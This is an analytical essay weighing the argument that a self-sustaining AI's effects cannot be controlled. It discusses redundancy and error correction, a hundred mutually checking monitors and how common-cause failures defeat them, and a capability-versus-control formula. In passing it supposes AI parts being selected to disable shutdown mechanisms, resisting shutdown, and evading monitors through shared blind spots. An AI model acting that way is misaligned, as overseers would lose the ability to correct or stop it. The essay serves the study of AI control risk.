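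Complete foresight is probably impossible, as Petillo argues, because a complete model of the world would have to include the AI that runs the model. But people have never had complete foresight about a major technology, and they sometimes correct harm they failed to foresee. Companies began using CFCs in refrigerators around 1930 without knowing that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the danger in the 1970s, governments agreed in 1987 to limit production, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. The theory's supporters have to show that an AI's unforeseen effects would be harder to correct than the damage from CFCs.

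### Aircraft, backups and factories

One reader of Petillo's summary objected that small errors don't have to build up into a disaster. He pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that they can add backups and avoid working at the limits of their ability. He argued that a more intelligent system should be even better at this.

A supporter agreed about existing systems, but replied that backups work well in aircraft partly because the software isn't constantly changing. This is fair, since ordinary software has its best record where its scope stays fixed and it changes slowly. Petillo added that a self-sustaining AI would manage far more than an aircraft and wouldn't depend on the living world.

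Another reply used the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Nobody was sitting next to it, and nobody died. Two earlier crashes had already given Boeing and its regulator strong reasons to improve their checks. The supporter imagined that one worker had been distracted by a text message and another had skipped an inspection after a bad morning. US accident investigators found instead that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that damaged rivets nearby could be repaired. The workers left no record of this, and the plane left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place.

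The actual cause supports his point that small oversights can combine in ways that a control system misses. He also conceded that control works "usually, for most kinds of problems, most of the time", and denied only that it works every time. But the accident doesn't show that errors keep accumulating. The regulator grounded similar planes, airlines inspected them and found loose parts on some, and mechanics fixed these. People could correct the problem because the first failure was survivable. The example would support the theory much better if an AI's first serious failure were likely to leave no one able to correct it.

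Errors can also cancel out, at least in simple components. Three copies of a circuit can decide an output by majority vote, as three versions of a program can. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. A majority vote among three such groups is wrong about 3 times in ten million. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that engineers can build reliable machines from unreliable parts in roughly this way, provided each part's error rate is below a threshold.

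Ellen's side accepts that this works for individual bits, but doubts that it extends to a large neural network or an automated economy. A system can store copies of a bit and compare them, but there is no correct copy of an economy to compare it with, and someone has to decide which changes count as errors. They add that selection might favour particular errors, in which case the errors wouldn't be random. This is a good reason not to apply the calculation to a whole AI, but it doesn't show that errors at that level can't be corrected.

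Automated factories are a closer comparison than aircraft. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has a plant where robots build other robots, and it can run for weeks without supervision. If self-maintaining machinery inevitably built up fatal faults, one might expect such plants to show early signs. Supporters of the theory reply that people still design the robots, supply the parts and repair what breaks, so variations in one robot aren't passed on to the robots it builds. The theory therefore doesn't apply to today's factories, but this also means that nobody has observed the process it describes.

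### Whether the argument would condemn humans too

Humans can't foresee all the effects of their actions either, and groups that grow faster can displace groups that hold back. So the same reasoning seems to imply that humans will destroy the living world even without AI.

Petillo replies that people's dependence on the living world acts as a check on them. A society that ruins its farmland starves, and its neighbours may learn from this. An AI made of metal and silicon could ruin all the farmland on Earth and keep running. He accepts that people may still destroy themselves, but thinks they have a choice that a self-sustaining AI would lack.

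Dependence is a weaker protection than this suggests, because people have wiped out many species they didn't need. A critic of Petillo's argument suggests that the AI could create a similar dependence for itself, for example by building a mechanism that would shut it down if its existence stopped being safe for people. Selection would then favour parts that kept people safe, as long as the mechanism worked. Ellen's side would expect selection to also favour parts that disabled the mechanism.

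Other critics point to cases where people resist evolutionary pressure. Birth rates have fallen in much of the world even though selection favours reproduction, and most Hindus in India don't eat beef. Ellen's side answers that among self-sufficient machines, restraint would have to be almost universal, because any group that didn't hold back could keep expanding. But a few people eating beef doesn't drive India's cows to extinction, partly because others can restrain them. Whether a few uncontrolled machines would be fatal depends on how quickly the rest could stop them, as in the factory example.

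### How long the long run is

Another objection is that almost anything possible will happen if one waits forever, so a proof about infinite time might not matter. Petillo says the argument doesn't assume infinite time, and Landry has suggested a timescale of a few hundred years. Neither derives a figure from the nine steps.

The timescale matters because small risks add up over the years, as they do over repeated self-modifications. Over 1,000 years, a 1% annual risk of a fatal loss of control makes disaster nearly certain, whereas an annual risk of one in a million adds up to only 0.1%. Even infinite time doesn't guarantee disaster if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the total never exceeds 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

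One supporter argues that the risk wouldn't fall like this. In ordinary engineering, people learn more about a machine over time, and it becomes easier to control. When the machine keeps learning too, he says, nobody can assume that the number of important unknowns will ever shrink. This might be true, but showing it would require evidence about whether an AI creates new unknowns faster than it resolves old ones.

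A critic therefore proposes comparing the risk of building advanced AI with what would happen without it. If people would otherwise die out in 500 years, and a well-designed AI could protect them for 5,000 years, building it could still be worthwhile. He also suggests that the AI could help people for 20 years and then destroy itself, which would leave little time for selection to act.

Landry doubts that every such AI, and every part of it, would cooperate with a shutdown. Petillo adds that a shutdown could itself select for the parts that are hardest to switch off, since those would be left running. This is a serious problem for an AI that already runs factories around the world, but much less so for one that has only run in a laboratory.

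The AI could also refuse to automate some tasks, so that it kept needing people. Petillo answers that someone else would then build an AI without this restriction. He may well be right, but his answer is about competition between developers and doesn't show whether the restricted AI could be controlled.

### A hundred monitors

The same critic proposed many layers of defence. In one version, an AI has 100 monitors that watch its values and each other. If one malfunctions, the other 99 raise the alarm and the AI replaces it. He argued that evolution could get past this defence only if all 100 monitors failed at the same time.

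Suppose each monitor has a probability of 0.1 of missing a harmful change. If they fail independently, the chance that all 100 miss it is

0.1¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰,

which is small enough to ignore over the lifetime of the universe. But suppose there is also a probability of 0.001 that a single cause makes them all fail together. With n monitors, the chance that all of them fail is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ.

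| Monitors | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1009 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01099 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.0010 |

The first three monitors are well worth having. After the fourth, adding more makes almost no difference, because the risk can't fall below 0.001. If that were the yearly risk, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years would be about 63%.

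Several likely causes could make the monitors fail together. They might have learned what counts as harm from the same data, or the AI might install the same faulty update on all of them. They might also all check for changes in the AI's values and miss a change in its factories. Selection makes this worse because the variants that spread are the ones the monitors fail to catch. If the monitors share a blind spot, those variants are likely to be ones it hides.

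To address some of this, the critic also proposes an AI made of 100 separate minds that must all agree before it acts. Only one mind would learn at a time, and the other 99 would replace it if it started to propose something terrible. This would stop one bad lesson from corrupting all of them at once, but it wouldn't remove a flaw they all shared from the start. An AI that rejects whatever 99 of its minds don't understand might also learn very little.

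The calculation doesn't show that monitoring must fail, because 0.001 is an invented number and designers can try to reduce it. Adding a different kind of protection, such as a physical limit on the electricity supply, would probably help more than adding another 100 similar monitors. But the number of monitors alone can't justify the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### A model of capability and control

Petillo has also tried to express the fifth step as a formula:

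y = xᵃ − xᵇ.

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive values being good. The exponent a describes how fast the power of the control system grows with capability, and b describes how fast the number of things to control grows. If b is larger than a, the formula gives a simple result:

1. The effect is positive when xᵃ > xᵇ.
2. For positive x, dividing both sides by xᵃ gives 1 > xᵇ⁻ᵃ.
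3. Since b − a is positive, this is true only when x is between 0 and 1.

With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, the effect is +0.25 at x = 0.5, zero at x = 1 and −2 at x = 2. Petillo suggests that an AI with x below 1 would be too weak to do anything important, such as stopping other people from building a dangerous AI. If so, an AI that was strong enough to protect the world could not be controlled.

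But the model doesn't say how capable an AI with x = 1 is. The limit falls at 1 only because both terms have the same weight. Suppose the control system starts out c times as strong, so that

y = c·xᵃ − xᵇ.

The effect is then positive as long as x < c^(1/(b−a)). With c = 100, a = 1 and b = 2, the limit is 100. If b is 1.1 instead, the limit is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. With c = 0.01, a = 1 and b = 2, it is 0.01. The danger could therefore begin with systems weaker than today's or at a level no machine will ever reach, and we can't determine which from the model.

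Even so, if b really is larger than a, there is some level of capability beyond which the harm exceeds the benefit, however large c is. An AI that kept growing more capable would eventually reach that level, so a better control system would only delay the problem. People would have to find that level and stop before reaching it.

Petillo treats whether b exceeds a as a factual question about how AI works, and says he doesn't know how to prove that it does. Nobody seems to have measured either exponent. They may not stay constant, since engineers can often make a system easier to control by dividing it into separate parts, as air traffic controllers do with airspace.

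### Where the argument stands

When a reader asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, a supporter replied that the reasoning used unfamiliar language and that people would first have to spend time understanding its premises. He asked them to put in at least a fifth of the time he spent explaining it. Critics answered that anyone who claims to have a proof has to present it in a form others can check. Petillo has written that the claim that complexity outpaces control depends on mathematics he can't follow, and that someone else is working on the proof. Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out choosing a system that people can check.

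The supporters have tried to involve outside researchers. Petillo lists a conversation with the futurist Anders Sandberg among his sources, and another supporter mentions three long calls with Sandberg and an edited transcript of the first. Taking part doesn't mean Sandberg accepts the conclusion. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, he discusses how hard it is to design reliable AI systems amid rapid change, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

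In June 2025, Sandberg, Landry, Petillo and Yampolskiy were among the researchers due to attend a workshop in Louisville, Kentucky. The *Limits to Control* workshop announcement lists a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, with the question "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" *Limits to Control Workshop*, a page by the host organisation HΩ, lists a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. No formal proof of substrate-needs convergence appears to have been published since.

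A proof that these effects can't be controlled would have to define which effects count as lethal, show that every possible control system must miss some of them, and show that the missed ones spread too fast for anything to stop them. The published argument makes a reasonable case that some effects will go unnoticed, but mostly assumes the rest. It is best treated as a conjecture about a process that could be dangerous, and the objections to the argument don't rule that process out.

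One critic who takes the danger seriously thinks claiming logical impossibility weakens the case. He would argue instead that building such an AI is unwise, because machines with different physical needs might gradually displace living things. Ellen replied that even if the problem were only unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development.
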